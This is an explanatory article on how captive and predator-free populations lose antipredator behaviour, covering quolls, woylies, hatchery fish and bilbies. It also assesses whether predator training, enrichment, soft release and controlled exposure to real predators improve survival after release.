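Jolly, Webb and Phillips (2018), in *The perils of paradise*, tested whether the island quolls had lost their fear of predators. Thirteen generations after the move, they compared wild-caught quolls from the island and the mainland, along with captive-born offspring of both groups. Each quoll got boxes of mealworms, some scented with dingo or feral cat and others with no added scent (Science News, *In a conservation catch-22, efforts to save quolls might endanger them*). The quolls had to push their snouts through a hole to reach the food (Yirka 2018, *Species found to lose fear of predators after 13 generations*). In such tests, biologists measure how much food an animal leaves behind, because a nervous animal gives up sooner.

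The mainland quolls and their captive-born offspring avoided the predator scents, while the island quolls and their offspring ate regardless of them.

The offspring matter most here because both the island and mainland groups grew up in captivity, away from predators. The mainland offspring were still wary of dingoes, while the island offspring were careless, so their own experience of predators can't explain the difference. Jolly and Phillips conclude in *Rapid evolution in predator-free conservation havens* that the island population had lost this wariness through evolution.

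The experiment leaves some doubt about whether wariness is inherited, because wary mothers might have passed caution on to their young by example or through their own condition during pregnancy. Breeding a second generation in captivity, or having mainland mothers rear island young, would separate inheritance from upbringing more clearly. The result also comes from a single island, and surviving a dingo takes more than avoiding a scent.

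### Two ways to lose a defence

If relaxed selection acts alone, a quoll with no fear of dingoes leaves as many young as any other. Fearless animals can then become more common or rarer by chance. The population grows more varied, but it doesn't steadily become bolder.

Captive oldfield mice seem to have changed in this way. McPhee compared mice from a Florida forest whose families had spent 35, 14, two or no generations in captivity. In an unfamiliar enclosure, only the 35-generation mice behaved differently from the rest. *Increased Behavioral Variation and the Calculation of Release Numbers for Reintroduction Programs* (Silverman and McPhee, 2004) reports that captive mice also varied more in their behaviour than wild ones, and attributes this to relaxed selection.

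Extra variation does harm even if the average animal stays the same, because more animals fall outside the range of behaviour that works in the wild. Silverman and McPhee worked out a "release ratio" for calculating how many captive-bred animals a programme needs to make up for this. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a mouse survives only if its boldness is within 1.5 points of the average, and that boldness follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1 point in wild mice and 1.5 points in captive mice. About 87% of the wild mice are then in the safe range, but only 68% of the captive ones. The programme would have to release 127 captive mice to get as many survivors as from 100 wild mice.

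Relaxed selection is probably too slow to explain the quolls. If 90% of the relevant gene copies in mainland quolls favoured wariness, picking 45 founders at random would typically shift that figure by three or four percentage points. Chance would matter even less once the island held thousands of quolls, so a common trait would almost never disappear this way in 13 generations.

Jolly and Phillips instead propose that natural selection acted against wariness. Within four years, with no predators to limit their numbers, the Astell quolls had outgrown what the island could support. After that, their main problem was competition with one another. Bolder quolls would then have eaten the food that cautious ones missed, and so left more young.

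Monitoring on Astell fits the first part of this explanation. Griffiths and colleagues found that the quolls' body condition and survival fell after the population peaked, and by 2014 the estimated number of females had dropped to 2,193. These figures show that the island was crowded, but they don't show that bold quolls won the competition for food. Jolly and Phillips offer their explanation as a hypothesis.

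Some biologists use "relaxed selection" for both processes. Carthey and Blumstein, in *Predicting Predator Recognition in a Changing World*, apply it to the loss of abilities that no longer help an animal and are a burden to keep. The distinction still matters in practice, because managers can reduce competition. If Jolly and Phillips are right, culling a crowded population or giving it extra food should slow the loss of wariness. If wariness is only drifting, neither should help much.

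### How large must the cost of caution be?

A simple model gives a rough answer. Every animal is either wary or bold, and offspring inherit their parent's type. Wariness costs a share *c* of an animal's fitness, which here means the number of young it leaves. Each animal faces an attack with probability *p* per generation, and bold animals then lose a share *L* of their fitness, while wary ones escape unharmed. In each generation, the odds of wary to bold animals multiply by

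(1 − *c*) / (1 − *pL*).

Suppose an island has no predators, so *p* = 0, and wariness reduces fitness by 20%. These numbers, like all the others in the model, are invented. A population that is 90% wary starts with nine wary animals for every bold one. After 13 generations, that ratio has fallen to 9 × 0.8¹³, or about 0.5, so only 33% of the animals are wary. If wariness did not reduce fitness, the share would stay at 90%.

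Predators can stop the decline in wariness. It stops when *pL* = *c*. With *c* at 0.2, for example, that means a quarter of the animals face an attack and the bold ones among them lose 80% of their fitness.

| Cost of wariness (*c*) | Wary after 13 generations, no predators | Wary after 13 generations, *pL* = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% | 99% |
| 0.1 | 70% | 98% |
| 0.2 | 33% | 90% |
| 0.3 | 8% | 61% |

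The loss of wariness is easy to miss at first. If wary animals leave 20% fewer offspring and there are no predators, 75% of the animals are still wary after five generations, so a manager who tested a few of them then would probably see nothing alarming.

As a group, the Astell quolls showed no aversion to predators. For a population to go from 90% wary to 5% in 13 generations, wary quolls would have to be about a third less fit than unwary ones in every generation. If the disadvantage began only when the population peaked in 2006, it would have to be about 40%. Selection that strong is conceivable on an island where food is running out, but a few missed meals seem unlikely to produce it. The model may also overstate or understate the disadvantage needed, because real wariness probably depends on many genes and partly on experience.

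### Woylies behind a fence

Jolly and Phillips warn that the same thing could be happening in havens around the world, since many are crowded. Woylies, which are small marsupials, are another example. In *Too small and carefree*, Harrison, Wayne and colleagues (2023) examined ten years of records from inside and outside a fenced haven in Western Australia. The woylies inside became less fearful, letting people get closer before they fled. Within four generations they had also become smaller, with shorter feet. Bold woylies ate before cautious ones, which is the kind of competition Jolly and Phillips describe.

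But the researchers couldn't tell whether the woylies had evolved. Scarce food can stunt animals without changing their genes, and an animal may grow calm simply because nothing ever attacks it.

In June 2022, biologists moved 16 woylies from this haven, and 20 from outside it, to a national park in South Australia where foxes and feral cats persist in low numbers. Seven months later they recaptured seven of the haven woylies and 12 of the others. Haven woylies were easier to trap, so the real difference in survival was probably larger. The biologists estimated that about 40% of the haven woylies had survived, compared with 70% of the others. With so few animals, the difference could be due to chance. Tracking during the first three months also revealed no deaths from predators.

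The survivors' behaviour suggests that some of the loss was reversible. Before the move, haven woylies were calmer than the others when people handled them. Afterwards, the recaptured haven woylies were as agitated as the rest. Individual animals had changed, so their earlier calm can't have been entirely inherited. An adult's small size doesn't change as quickly, which may be one reason the haven woylies still seemed to fare worse.

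### One generation in a hatchery

Fish provide better evidence of inherited harm because biologists can control their parentage. Steelhead are trout that migrate to the sea and return to rivers to breed. On the Hood River in Oregon, a hatchery bred some steelhead from two wild parents and others from one wild parent and one hatchery-raised parent. It reared all the young together, so they had the same experience of captivity. *On the reproductive success of early-generation hatchery fish in the wild* reports Araki and colleagues' finding that, when these fish bred in the wild, those with a hatchery-raised parent left only 55–60% as many offspring as those with two wild parents. The difference came from one more generation of captivity on one side of the family.

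Relaxed selection can't easily explain this, because it wouldn't make hatchery fish do better than wild fish in captivity. *Heritable Genetic Effects Caused by a Single Generation of Captive Breeding* (Christie, Yin and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work on the Hood River in which first-generation hatchery fish left 15% fewer offspring than wild fish when they bred in the wild, but nearly twice as many in captivity.

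Blouin, Wrey and colleagues (2021) tested this trade-off in *Offspring of first-generation hatchery steelhead trout (Oncorhynchus mykiss) grow faster*, using about 20 families from hatchery parents and 20 from wild parents. They raised young from each family in both hatchery tanks and artificial streams. The young of hatchery parents grew faster in the tanks but were less likely to survive in the streams.

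Loss of wariness may not have been the cause. The streams had no large aquatic predators, although kingfishers got in, and the fish there had to find natural food. In the tanks, the fish had more food than they could eat. Larger fish are more likely to survive at sea, so a hatchery may favour whichever fish grow fastest on rich food in crowded conditions. This complicates the advice to feed animals in havens, because plentiful food can reduce one kind of competition and still select for traits that are harmful in the wild.

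Christie and colleagues also compared gene activity in steelhead from another Oregon river. They raised all the young under the same conditions and found 385 genes whose activity differed between those with two hatchery parents and those with two wild parents. They then compared young that had a hatchery mother and a wild father with young that had a wild mother and a hatchery father, and found only five such genes. If the mother's condition had caused the original differences, many more genes should have differed here. The result is therefore evidence against a maternal explanation, which remains possible for the quolls. The differences could still come from chemical marks that parents pass on without any change to the genes themselves.

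Some hatcheries do much less harm. *Supportive breeding boosts natural population abundance with minimal negative impacts on fitness* covers 13 years of a Chinook salmon programme. Genetic data from 7,481 fish showed no significant overall difference in breeding success between hatchery-raised and wild fish, apart from one result for males. In some years, though, the study could not have detected a reduction of less than 50%.

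### Why some defences last

Defences can also survive long after a population loses contact with the predator they evolved against. According to *Overcoming the phantoms of the past*, California ground squirrels can still recognise rattlesnakes after more than 70,000 years without contact. The paper also discusses two species of pitviper that still defend themselves much as their mainland relatives do, 11,000 years after rising seas or other changes cut off their islands.

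In the model, such a defence can last long without predators only if it barely reduces fitness. With one generation a year, a reduction of just 0.003% would lower the share of squirrels that recognise rattlesnakes from 90% to 50% over 70,000 years. The effect of recognition on fitness may really be that small, because a squirrel that never sees a snake never wastes time avoiding one. An animal that keeps looking up from its food, by contrast, loses feeding time every day.

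Astell had no dingoes, so quolls there had no dingo scent to avoid, and the aversion itself should have put them at almost no disadvantage. Jolly and Phillips's explanation therefore works only if fear of dingo scent is tied to general caution, so that competition for food removed both together.

The multipredator hypothesis holds that prey keep their defences against an absent predator as long as they still face some other predator. It also assumes that defences come to be inherited together. Where both hawks and foxes hunt, an animal that flees only from hawks may soon be killed by a fox, so selection favours animals with both defences, and over time the two become linked. Moseby and colleagues explain that even with predators as different as birds and mammals, the presence of one may preserve prey's defences against the other. In the model, *p* would then cover attacks by every kind of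 predator, and wariness would decline only when all these attacks together were too rare for its benefits to outweigh its drawbacks.

Tammar wallabies fit the hypothesis well. Carthey and Blumstein report that wallabies on islands without mammal predators could still respond to such predators if other kinds of predator lived there. On islands with no predators, the wallabies quickly lost this ability.

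Sprint speed in lizards on Greek islands shows a similar pattern. *What Need for Speed?* reports that lizards were fastest on islands with mammal predators, slowest on islands with no predators, and in between on islands with only other kinds of predator. But lizards on those last islands may need their speed to escape the predators they still have, so the result doesn't prove that one defence preserves another.

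*Sustained predation pressure may prevent the loss of anti‐predator traits* (Harrison, Phillips and colleagues, 2024) compared woylies in two havens with woylies living outside each fence. One haven had no mammal predators, and its woylies averaged 1,225 g, compared with 1,440 g outside. They were also calmer when handled and ate more at feeding stations, including those that smelled of fox. The second haven contained chuditch, marsupial predators closely related to the northern quoll. Woylies there behaved like those outside and weighed nearly as much, at 1,120 g compared with 1,185 g.

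The chuditch may have preserved the woylies' defences, and the researchers suggest keeping some mammal predators in havens for this reason. But the second haven opened in 2016, six years after the first, so its woylies had also had less time to change. Birds of prey and predatory reptiles hunted in both havens, yet the woylies in the first did not keep their defences, which counts against the idea that any predator is enough. Perhaps the remaining predators must hunt in a similar way to the missing ones, or attack often enough for caution to be an advantage.

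A defence that seems lost may only be dormant. Carthey and Blumstein suggest that an encounter with a predator can quickly revive an inherited response after a moderate time without predators, as happened with elk when wolves returned to Yellowstone National Park. They can't say how long that time is for any given species. For the quolls, 13 generations may have been too long. In *Training fails to elicit behavioral change in a marsupial*, Jolly, Webb and colleagues (2020) gave captive-born island quolls electric shocks in the presence of live dingoes and dogs, but afterwards the quolls avoided dingo scent no more than before. Either the training was too weak, or the quolls no longer had a fear that training could revive.

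## Does training before release keep animals alive?

Antipredator training teaches animals to fear a predator before release, and it usually changes how they behave in a pen. Its effect on survival after release is much less certain, because few researchers have counted deaths among both trained and untrained animals. The island quolls that still ignored dingo scent after training were hard to teach, perhaps because their fear had disappeared over generations. Captive-bred animals with recent wild ancestors should be easier to teach.

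### How trainers teach fear

Most training relies on classical conditioning, in which an animal learns that one event predicts another. If a light comes on just before an electric shock, the animal soon reacts to the light alone. In antipredator training, the predator takes the place of the light. A typical course goes like this:

1. The trainer shows the animal a model of the predator, or presents its scent or call.
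2. At the same time, the trainer frightens the animal, for example with a loud noise, a chase or a recording of its own species' alarm calls.
3. The trainer repeats the lesson once or twice, changing the model's posture and the place where it appears.
4. Once the animal has calmed down, the trainer presents the model without the fright and records whether the animal flees, hides or watches it.

Griffin and colleagues found that most animals in controlled experiments learned after one or two pairings. That makes sense, because an animal that needed ten encounters with a fox to learn to fear foxes would rarely survive all ten.

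Conservation Evidence's *Train captive-bred mammals to avoid predators* describes a typical trial from 1992 with 22 rufous hare-wallabies, a small Australian marsupial. A model fox or cat burst out of a box with a loud noise and crossed the pen while alarm calls played. Another version jumped at any wallaby that came within three metres, and a trainer squirted the wallaby with a water pistol. Before training, the wallabies spent 27–33% of their time out of the model's sight. After three nights of training, this rose to 37–45%, so they were still in view more than half the time.

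How trainers frighten the animals matters. Griffin and colleagues doubt that a squirt of water feels much like an attack. Electric shocks work in the laboratory, but wild animals rarely survive a painful attack, so they may have had little opportunity to evolve the ability to learn from one. Signals from an animal's own species are more promising. Injured minnows release a chemical from their skin that alarms other minnows. Minnows that had never met a pike learned to fear its odour after smelling it together with this chemical.

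Trainers must also choose between a model predator and a live one. A live fox has the movement, smell and sound of a wild fox, so what an animal learns from it should carry over more easily to other foxes. But it can also injure or infect the animals, and it is hard to control. For these reasons, Griffin and colleagues recommended models.

### What can go wrong

Too much training can undo its own effect. An animal that repeatedly sees a stuffed fox without being harmed may stop reacting to it, just as zoo animals stop reacting to keepers, so trainers keep the training short and vary the fox's position.

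Training can also teach an animal to fear the wrong thing. An animal trained with one fox model in one corner may learn to fear that corner, or every four-legged animal. Fear of harmless animals reduces feeding time, and a released animal that is still learning to find food can't spare much. Training with several fox models in different postures helps the animal learn what foxes have in common.

Small pens can also teach animals to stop fleeing too soon. If an animal reaches the fence after five metres, it may learn that five metres is far enough. This matters less with ambush predators, because they usually give up once the prey notices them.

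Finally, animals can forget their training. In the studies that Griffin and colleagues reviewed, minnows still reacted two months after training and rhesus monkeys after three. But Siberian polecats, relatives of the ferret, had stopped reacting when tested after 30 days, as had the hare-wallabies after eight months. The studies show only whether the animals reacted when tested, so the wallabies could have forgotten at any time in those eight months.

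Forgetting may do less harm in the wild than these figures suggest. None of the animals had met a real predator since training, whereas a released animal that survives an encounter can learn from it. Deaths also tend to be most frequent soon after release, so a fear that lasts a month may protect animals when they are most at risk.

### Why so few trials count deaths

Training can change animals' behaviour without helping them survive. Trainers showed the polecats a model badger while shooting elastic bands at them, and afterwards the polecats ran to their burrows faster and hid for longer. But training made no difference to their survival after release. When Griffin and colleagues wrote their review in 2000, they knew of only one other experiment that had measured survival. It found that training with dogs helped the masked bobwhites survive.

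Twenty years later, the evidence for land animals was still thin. Rowell, Magrath and Magrath (2020), in *Predator-awareness training in terrestrial vertebrates*, found 40 studies of 29 species. The great majority reported that training changed behaviour, but few measured whether trained animals survived better. West (2017) also found few studies in which artificial predator cues improved survival, and named 2005 work by White and colleagues as an exception.

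There are understandable reasons for this gap. *Examining the efficacy of anti-predator training for increasing survival in conservation translocations* (Greggor, Price and Shier, 2019) notes that a survival test needs a comparison group, which usually means releasing some animals untrained. Managers may be unwilling to do that if the species is endangered and the training might work. They also tend to have few animals and little money for research. Many therefore measure behaviour instead of survival, although for many species no one has checked whether animals that do well in the behavioural test also live longer. Greggor and colleagues suggest testing methods on more common relatives, and on hatchery fish, which people release in large numbers for other reasons.

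Even a trial with a comparison group can be inconclusive. *Can predator avoidance training improve reintroduction outcomes for the greater bilby* (Moseby, Cameron and Crisp, 2012) compared bilbies trained to recognise cats with untrained bilbies, both in a predator-free area and where cats and foxes lived. According to Arid Recovery, the reserve that the bilbies came from, only one trained and one untrained bilby died in the first six months after the release among cats. The trial found no survival benefit from training, but with only two deaths it had little chance of detecting one.

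*Sniffing out danger* also did not show whether training helps animals survive after release. The study taught captive eastern barred bandicoots to avoid cat urine, then released six trained and five untrained animals on an Australian peninsula with about one cat per square kilometre. Seven months later, both groups had survived well.

Suppose 40% of untrained animals survive and training raises this to 59%, which would be an excellent result. By a rough calculation, researchers would need about 107 animals in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual standard of statistical significance. Few programmes for endangered mammals have that many to release at once, so the lack of a significant effect in a small trial is only weak evidence that training doesn't work.

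### Trials with enough deaths to compare

One of the clearest tests involved the houbara bustard, a large desert bird that spends most of its time on the ground. Van Heezik and colleagues released captive-bred houbaras in Saudi Arabia between 1995 and 1997. Conservation Evidence's *Use ‘anti-predator training’ to improve survival after release* (2013) describes how trainers led a hand-reared fox on a leash into some of the birds' cage for 12 sessions of 40 seconds to 15 minutes. The fox wore a muzzle in eight of the sessions. Other birds saw a model fox that lunged at them.

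| Training | Trained birds killed by predators | Untrained birds killed by predators |
|---|---|---|
| Live fox | 8 of 18 (44%) | 15 of 18 (83%) |
| Model fox | 8 of 15 (53%) | 4 of 11 (36%) |

Training with a live fox appears to have improved survival greatly, while training with a model fox did not improve it. But survival also differed greatly between the two groups of untrained birds, so conditions probably varied between releases, and training may show less benefit where predators kill fewer birds. The result is good evidence that training with a live fox can help, but weaker evidence that it works better than training with a model. Three birds were seriously injured during the live-fox training, and one of them later died. Larger cages and a tighter muzzle on the fox prevented further injuries.

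Ross (2019) found that bilbies that had lived alongside cats before release also survived better than bilbies from a predator-free area. But a stuffed predator can provoke a strong reaction too. In a trial where trainers exposed black-tailed prairie dogs to live ferrets, live rattlesnakes and a stuffed hawk, only the hawk made the animals flee.

In that trial, Shier and Owings randomly assigned 18 captive-born young prairie dogs to training or to sessions with a harmless rabbit. They played recorded alarm calls whenever a predator appeared, and ran four sessions a week for two weeks. They then released all the animals into an empty colony in New Mexico. A year later, more of the trained animals were alive, although Conservation Evidence gives no figures.

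The next experiment tested whether young prairie dogs learn better from an experienced adult. Shier and Owings (2007), in *Effects of social learning on predator training and postrelease survival*, trained captive-reared young with or without an adult female present. Over five weeks, the young met a ferret, a rattlesnake, a hawk and a harmless rabbit two or three times each. Those trained with an adult became warier of all three predators than those trained without one, and more of them were alive one year after release. Their survival did not differ from that of wild-reared young.

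The behavioural tests would have predicted worse survival for the trained young. On every measure except use of shelter, wild-reared young distinguished more sharply between predators than trained young did. Either these finer distinctions matter little for survival, or the trial was too small to detect the deaths they would have prevented. Behaviour in a pen can mislead in both directions. The polecats' behaviour changed clearly without improving their survival, while these prairie dogs seemed to survive as well as wild-reared ones despite reacting less precisely.

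### One method, two results in salmon

Hatcheries can supply the large numbers of animals that mammal trials lack. Klemme, Hyvärinen and Karvonen (2025), in *Survival benefits of antipredator training in captive-reared salmon*, trained young Atlantic salmon to fear pike and then released them into artificial outdoor streams. A wire mesh across each stream kept free-swimming pike in one section but let salmon pass through. The team ran two experiments, with different results.

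In the first study, two-year-old salmon had two training sessions in a narrow channel. Water from a tank of pike flowed over them, and after five minutes the researchers added a bag of freshly killed salmon with punctured skin, which released alarm chemicals. Training had little to add because untrained salmon already avoided pike. When a pike swam free, trained and untrained salmon both cut the time they spent in its section by about 87%.

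The trained salmon were worse at avoiding a caged pike. They spent only 23% less time near it, a change that could have been due to chance, while the untrained salmon spent 77% less. The researchers suggest that repeated exposure to pike odour may have habituated the trained fish, or that training in a confined space had taught them to keep still instead of moving away. Pike killed only five of the 54 salmon that shared a stream with a free pike, two trained and three untrained, which was too few to measure a survival benefit.

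The second experiment used year-old salmon and larger training tanks. The trained salmon had three ten-minute sessions with a live pike in a cage beside dead salmon. The fish then spent a week, instead of 22 hours, in streams with several pike. Pike killed 161 of the 472 salmon, and the trained fish had a 38% lower risk of death than the untrained fish.

That reduction means roughly 41% of the untrained salmon and 28% of the trained ones died during the week. In a group of 80, training would save about ten fish, but the researchers killed four to provide the alarm chemicals. The 95% confidence interval is also wide, from a 6% to a 59% lower risk. The team trained whole tanks at a time and lost data from two streams, so the result is based on three trained groups and three untrained groups.

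So much changed between the experiments that no one can say which change mattered. The salmon may have learned more from a live pike than from pike odour alone. Alternatively, the older salmon may have had less energy for learning because they were going through the physical changes that prepare them for the sea. Hatcheries often release salmon at this stage, so it would be useful to know whether they learn less during it.

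Both experiments also ended in fenced streams, where a salmon could always retreat to a section without pike. Klemme and colleagues found only four earlier studies of whether training helps fish survive in natural or semi-natural conditions. Two reported better survival and two found no difference.

### What the pooled results show

Combining small studies can reveal an effect that none of them could detect alone. *Does pre-conditioning improve wildlife translocation* (DeGregorio, Tetzlaff and colleagues, 2020) pooled 108 results, 59 of them about survival, from 41 studies. It compares antipredator training with two broader kinds of preparation, enrichment (keeping animals in complex enclosures that encourage natural behaviour) and soft release (holding them in pens at the release site until they are used to it).

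The analysis measured effects as odds ratios, where a ratio of 2 means that preparation doubles the odds of survival. The last column below converts each ratio into a survival rate for prepared animals, assuming 40% of unprepared animals survive.

| Preparation | Results of all kinds | Odds ratio for survival (95% interval) | Survival, if 40% of unprepared animals survive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Antipredator training | 7 | 2.14 (1.34–3.40) | 59% |
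| Enrichment | 28 | 1.55 (1.01–2.39) | 51% |
| Soft release | 73 | 1.47 (1.07–2.02) | 49% |

DeGregorio and colleagues describe odds ratios as how many "times more likely" animals are to survive, which overstates the benefit. An increase in survival from 40% to 59% has an odds ratio of 2.14, but it makes survival only about one and a half times as likely.

Antipredator training ranks highest, but it has only seven results, and at least one of those measured movement rather than survival. The three intervals also overlap so much that a few more studies could easily change the ranking. Greggor and colleagues warn that published research on training is probably biased towards positive results and successful releases, which would inflate the pooled figure.

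The evidence is strongest for fish, with an odds ratio of 1.51 and an interval from 1.13 to 2.03. For mammals the ratio was 1.38, but the interval ran from 0.85 to 2.24, so preparation may have made no difference or even done slight harm. For birds the interval ran from 0.25 to 9.95, which is too wide to be useful. Young animals clearly benefited, with a ratio of 1.94. This fits the idea that they have the most left to learn, though programmes also release many captive-bred animals young.

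### Practice at living wild

Released animals face starvation as well as predators, as the parrots in Arizona showed. Black-footed ferrets live on prairie dogs and shelter in their burrows, so a ferret raised in a cage on prepared food lacks practice at both hunting and finding cover. Managers in the United States have therefore put ferrets in outdoor pens before release, where they live in natural burrows and kill live prairie dogs. Some adults spent one to four months in these pens. DeGregorio and colleagues cite 1999 work by Biggins and colleagues as evidence that experience before release is important for ferrets' survival. Because the pens provide prey, burrows and room to run all at once, we can't tell from a survival benefit which of them matters most.

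Sometimes time in a predator-free field is enough to change how animals react to predators. Captive-bred European hamsters in France tended to attack a ferret instead of hiding from it, which would probably be fatal in the wild. In *Improving the success of reinforcement programs*, Fleitz, Enstipp and colleagues (2023) put 15 of them in a fenced and netted field for two weeks and left 12 in their cages. The team recaptured ten of the field hamsters in time for a second test with a moving stuffed fox. Their response had changed significantly, while the caged hamsters' had not, and most of the changes lasted a month.

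Both groups had already faced the fox once, when an experimenter moved it to mimic attacks. That encounter alone can't explain the change, because the caged hamsters went through it too. Perhaps digging burrows and moving through cover revived a habit of hiding that small cages had suppressed. The study did not measure survival, and keeping hamsters alive is the programme's main difficulty. In some years, up to 91% of released hamsters died within four months.

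Enrichment does not always help. *Thinking outside the box* (Tetzlaff, 2019) compared 32 eastern box turtles, half raised in naturalistic enclosures and half in plain ones. At eight months, the turtles from naturalistic enclosures avoided raccoon urine more than the others did, but a year later the difference had gone. After release, six of the 16 turtles from naturalistic enclosures survived, compared with eight of the 16 from plain ones. With so few turtles, that difference could easily be due to chance.

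Time in captivity mattered more. Ten of the 20 turtles released after 21 months survived, compared with four of the 12 released after nine months. The older turtles were larger, and body mass was the best predictor of survival. Plain enclosures had an advantage here because turtles in them ate more and grew faster. Being too big for a predator to eat may protect a young turtle better than recognising the predator, and captivity is well suited to raising large turtles.

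Trainers can teach some skills as habits, without frightening the animals. Foxes killed all 17 cheer pheasants that biologists released in northern Pakistan in 1981, probably because the birds nested on the ground and had little fear. From 1982, workers chased the captive birds up into trees every evening. Between 10% and 15% of the 305 birds released in 1986 and 1988–89 survived at least a year. Conservation Evidence reports that survival seemed to improve, but the programme released no untrained birds at the same time for comparison.

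### Help at the release site

Managers can also support animals after release instead of relying on training beforehand. The programme for golden lion tamarins, small monkeys from Brazil's Atlantic forest, tried both. It first trained captive-born tamarins to search for food and climb on natural branches. Training alone seemed to do little for their survival, and the programme came to rely more on feeding and monitoring them in the forest. There, the tamarins could learn from real trees and fruit while managers made sure they did not starve because of an early mistake.

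Bird projects show a similar pattern. BirdGuides' *Behaviour-based management is key to avian reintroduction projects* summarises Roberts and Luther's review of 91 projects. The successful ones tended to offer wild food before release, let the birds get used to the site and keep feeding them afterwards. But the review compared different projects, and one that can afford months of feeding can probably also afford better staff and a better site, which may explain some of its success.

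Soft release most reliably affects how far animals travel. Resende, Viana-Junior and colleagues (2021), in *What is better for animal conservation translocation programs*, pooled 61 comparisons of soft and direct release from 17 studies. Soft release did better by 0.44 standard deviations, so a typical soft-released animal did better than about two thirds of those released directly. The benefit came mainly from shorter movements, especially in reptiles. For birds and mammals, the two methods had similar results, and captive-born animals gained no more than wild-born ones.

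Staying near the release site helps only if the site is safe. Animals that wander off may leave good habitat or lose their group, as most of the captive-bred parrots did. But the three parrots that stayed by the food in Arizona were easy prey once a goshawk found them.

Thomas and colleagues found higher survival among soft-released large carnivores, which seems to conflict with Resende and colleagues' result for mammals. But the Thomas study compared animals from many projects, and well-run projects may have used soft release more often. Resende and colleagues also defined soft release broadly enough to include training and extra food, so their average may obscure methods that work well for particular species.

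### The quolls that learned only about toads

Animals can fully learn what their training teaches and still die after release. Northern quolls die when they eat cane toads, so trainers need to teach them to dislike the taste of toads rather than to run away from them. Griffin and colleagues explain that an animal will avoid a food if its taste was followed by sickness, but not if it was followed by an electric shock. Trainers therefore feed quolls toad meat containing a drug that causes nausea.

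In the Kakadu release, the 22 Astell Island quolls with this training outlived the seven without it, but dingoes then killed many of them.

One danger can hide the benefit of training against another. If toads kill a share *t* of untrained quolls, and dingoes independently kill a share *d* of all quolls, then (1 − *t*)(1 − *d*) of the untrained quolls survive. If training prevents all toad deaths, 1 − *d* of the trained quolls survive. With invented values of 90% for toads and 80% for dingoes, training raises survival tenfold, from 2% to 20%, but 80% of the trained quolls still die.

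If dingoes kill 98%, even perfect toad training leaves only 2% of the quolls alive. A trial with 20 trained quolls would then have a two in three chance of ending with no survivors. Anyone who counted only survivors would conclude that the training had failed, even though every quoll had learned to avoid toads. Trials should therefore record what killed each animal as well as how many died.

Before choosing what to teach, managers need to know which dangers at the site are likely to kill the animals and which ones they can already handle. A second course of training might not have helped the Astell quolls, because a later attempt to teach island quolls to avoid dingo scent failed. Managers could instead reduce the number of dingoes at the release site, or breed from mainland quolls whose families had kept their fear of dingoes.

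## Does living with a few real predators prepare animals better?

Trainers have to decide beforehand which dangers to teach, and teaching the quolls to avoid toads did not protect them from dingoes. Controlled predator exposure involves less guessing. Managers let prey live with a small number of real predators for months or years, then release the survivors or their descendants.

Moseby and colleagues proposed the method in 2015, mainly for Australian mammals threatened by cats and foxes. They expect an animal to learn more from surviving a real attack than from a stuffed fox and a water pistol, and its companions and young may then learn from the survivor. They also expect predators to kill the most naive animals first, leaving warier ones to breed. Selection may also favour traits that no trainer would think to look for, such as better camouflage or a weaker scent.

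In outline, the proposal works like this:

1. Managers choose an island or fenced reserve with plenty of prey, and keep a neighbouring area free of predators as insurance.
2. They add sterilised predators with radio collars, so that the predators can't breed and people can find them again.
3. They count the prey and remove the predators if the population is in danger.
4. They test successive generations, gradually raise the number of predators towards the level outside, and then release some of the prey.

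Some prey will die, and the survivors will have less genetic diversity. Moseby and colleagues accept both losses if the population can eventually live in the wild. A programme with only 40 animals left could hardly take that risk, but a crowded haven may have animals to spare. At Arid Recovery, a fenced reserve in South Australia, burrowing bettongs in one paddock increased from 30 to an estimated 1,532 in 17 years and damaged the vegetation.

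Biologists have tried the method there with bettongs and bilbies, using feral cats, which are a hard test because neither species evolved with them. *In situ predator conditioning of naive prey prior to reintroduction* (Blumstein, Letnic and Moseby, 2019) describes how bilbies with no experience of predators left their burrows more cautiously when dog droppings were nearby, but did not react to cat droppings. Bilbies have lived alongside dingoes for at least 3,000 years and alongside cats for less than 200. Exposure therefore had to make up for evolutionary isolation as well as a lack of experience.

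### The bilby experiment

In late 2014, biologists moved 47 bilbies from predator-free paddocks into a 26-square-kilometre paddock with cats. Over the next two years, the paddock held roughly one to nine cats (0.04 to 0.35 per square kilometre). *Reversing the effects of evolutionary prey naiveté through controlled predator exposure* (Ross, Letnic and colleagues, 2019) tested whether those two years had prepared the population for release.

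In June 2017, the team caught 23 bilbies from this paddock and 24 from a predator-free one. It released each bilby at a randomly chosen rabbit warren in a third paddock, which covered 37 square kilometres and held ten cats. The team fitted 21 bilbies from each population with radio transmitters on their tails and tracked them daily for up to 40 days.

| Outcome | Bilbies that had lived with cats | Bilbies that had not |
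|---|---|---|
| Number with transmitters | 21 | 21 |
| Died in the first week | 14% | 43% |
| Died by day 40, among those with known fates | 33% | 71% |

Cats seem to have caused all the deaths, since tests found cat DNA on all 14 carcasses. The difference in survival over the 40 days had a *p*-value of 0.042, just below the usual 0.05 cutoff for statistical significance. If exposure had no effect, a difference at least this large would turn up by chance about 4% of the time.

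The percentages for day 40 don't match the paper's counts of 14 deaths, 16 surviving bilbies and 12 lost transmitters. They do match ten deaths among 14 naive bilbies and four among 12 exposed ones, but that would mean 12 survivors and 16 lost transmitters, so these two counts may be swapped in the paper. The first-week percentages don't have this problem, because they correspond to three and nine deaths out of 21.

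The release paddock was a realistic test of life with cats, with 0.27 per square kilometre compared with an average of about 0.18 in arid Australia. But the exposed bilbies had already lived with similar densities. Blumstein and Ross's team describe their earlier exposure as about five cats in 26 square kilometres, or 0.19 per square kilometre, and by April 2017 cameras had identified enough cats for a density of 0.35. The exposed bilbies may therefore have moved to a paddock with a lower density of cats than before. The release paddock also had no foxes or dingoes, which many bilbies outside the reserve would meet.

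Before the release, the team tested 36 bilbies one at a time in a small pen with an artificial burrow. In the first five minutes after coming out, the exposed bilbies moved less and spent more time under plants than the naive ones. Cats use movement to find prey, so this could well have helped. The difference was gone after ten minutes, perhaps because no threat had appeared.

The team had expected exposed bilbies to use more burrows and switch between them more often, but both groups used about the same number. Bilbies are mostly solitary, yet the exposed ones were more likely to share a burrow, which the team had not predicted. Sharing might help them detect danger.

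### Did the bilbies learn, or did the naive ones die?

Forty days is long enough to cover the most dangerous period after release, but too short to show whether the exposed bilbies would live longer or raise more young. Transmitters don't stay on a bilby's tail for long, and more than a quarter fell off before the forty days were over. The experiment also compared only one paddock with cats and one without, so any other difference between the two, such as the rabbits in the cat paddock, could have contributed to the result.

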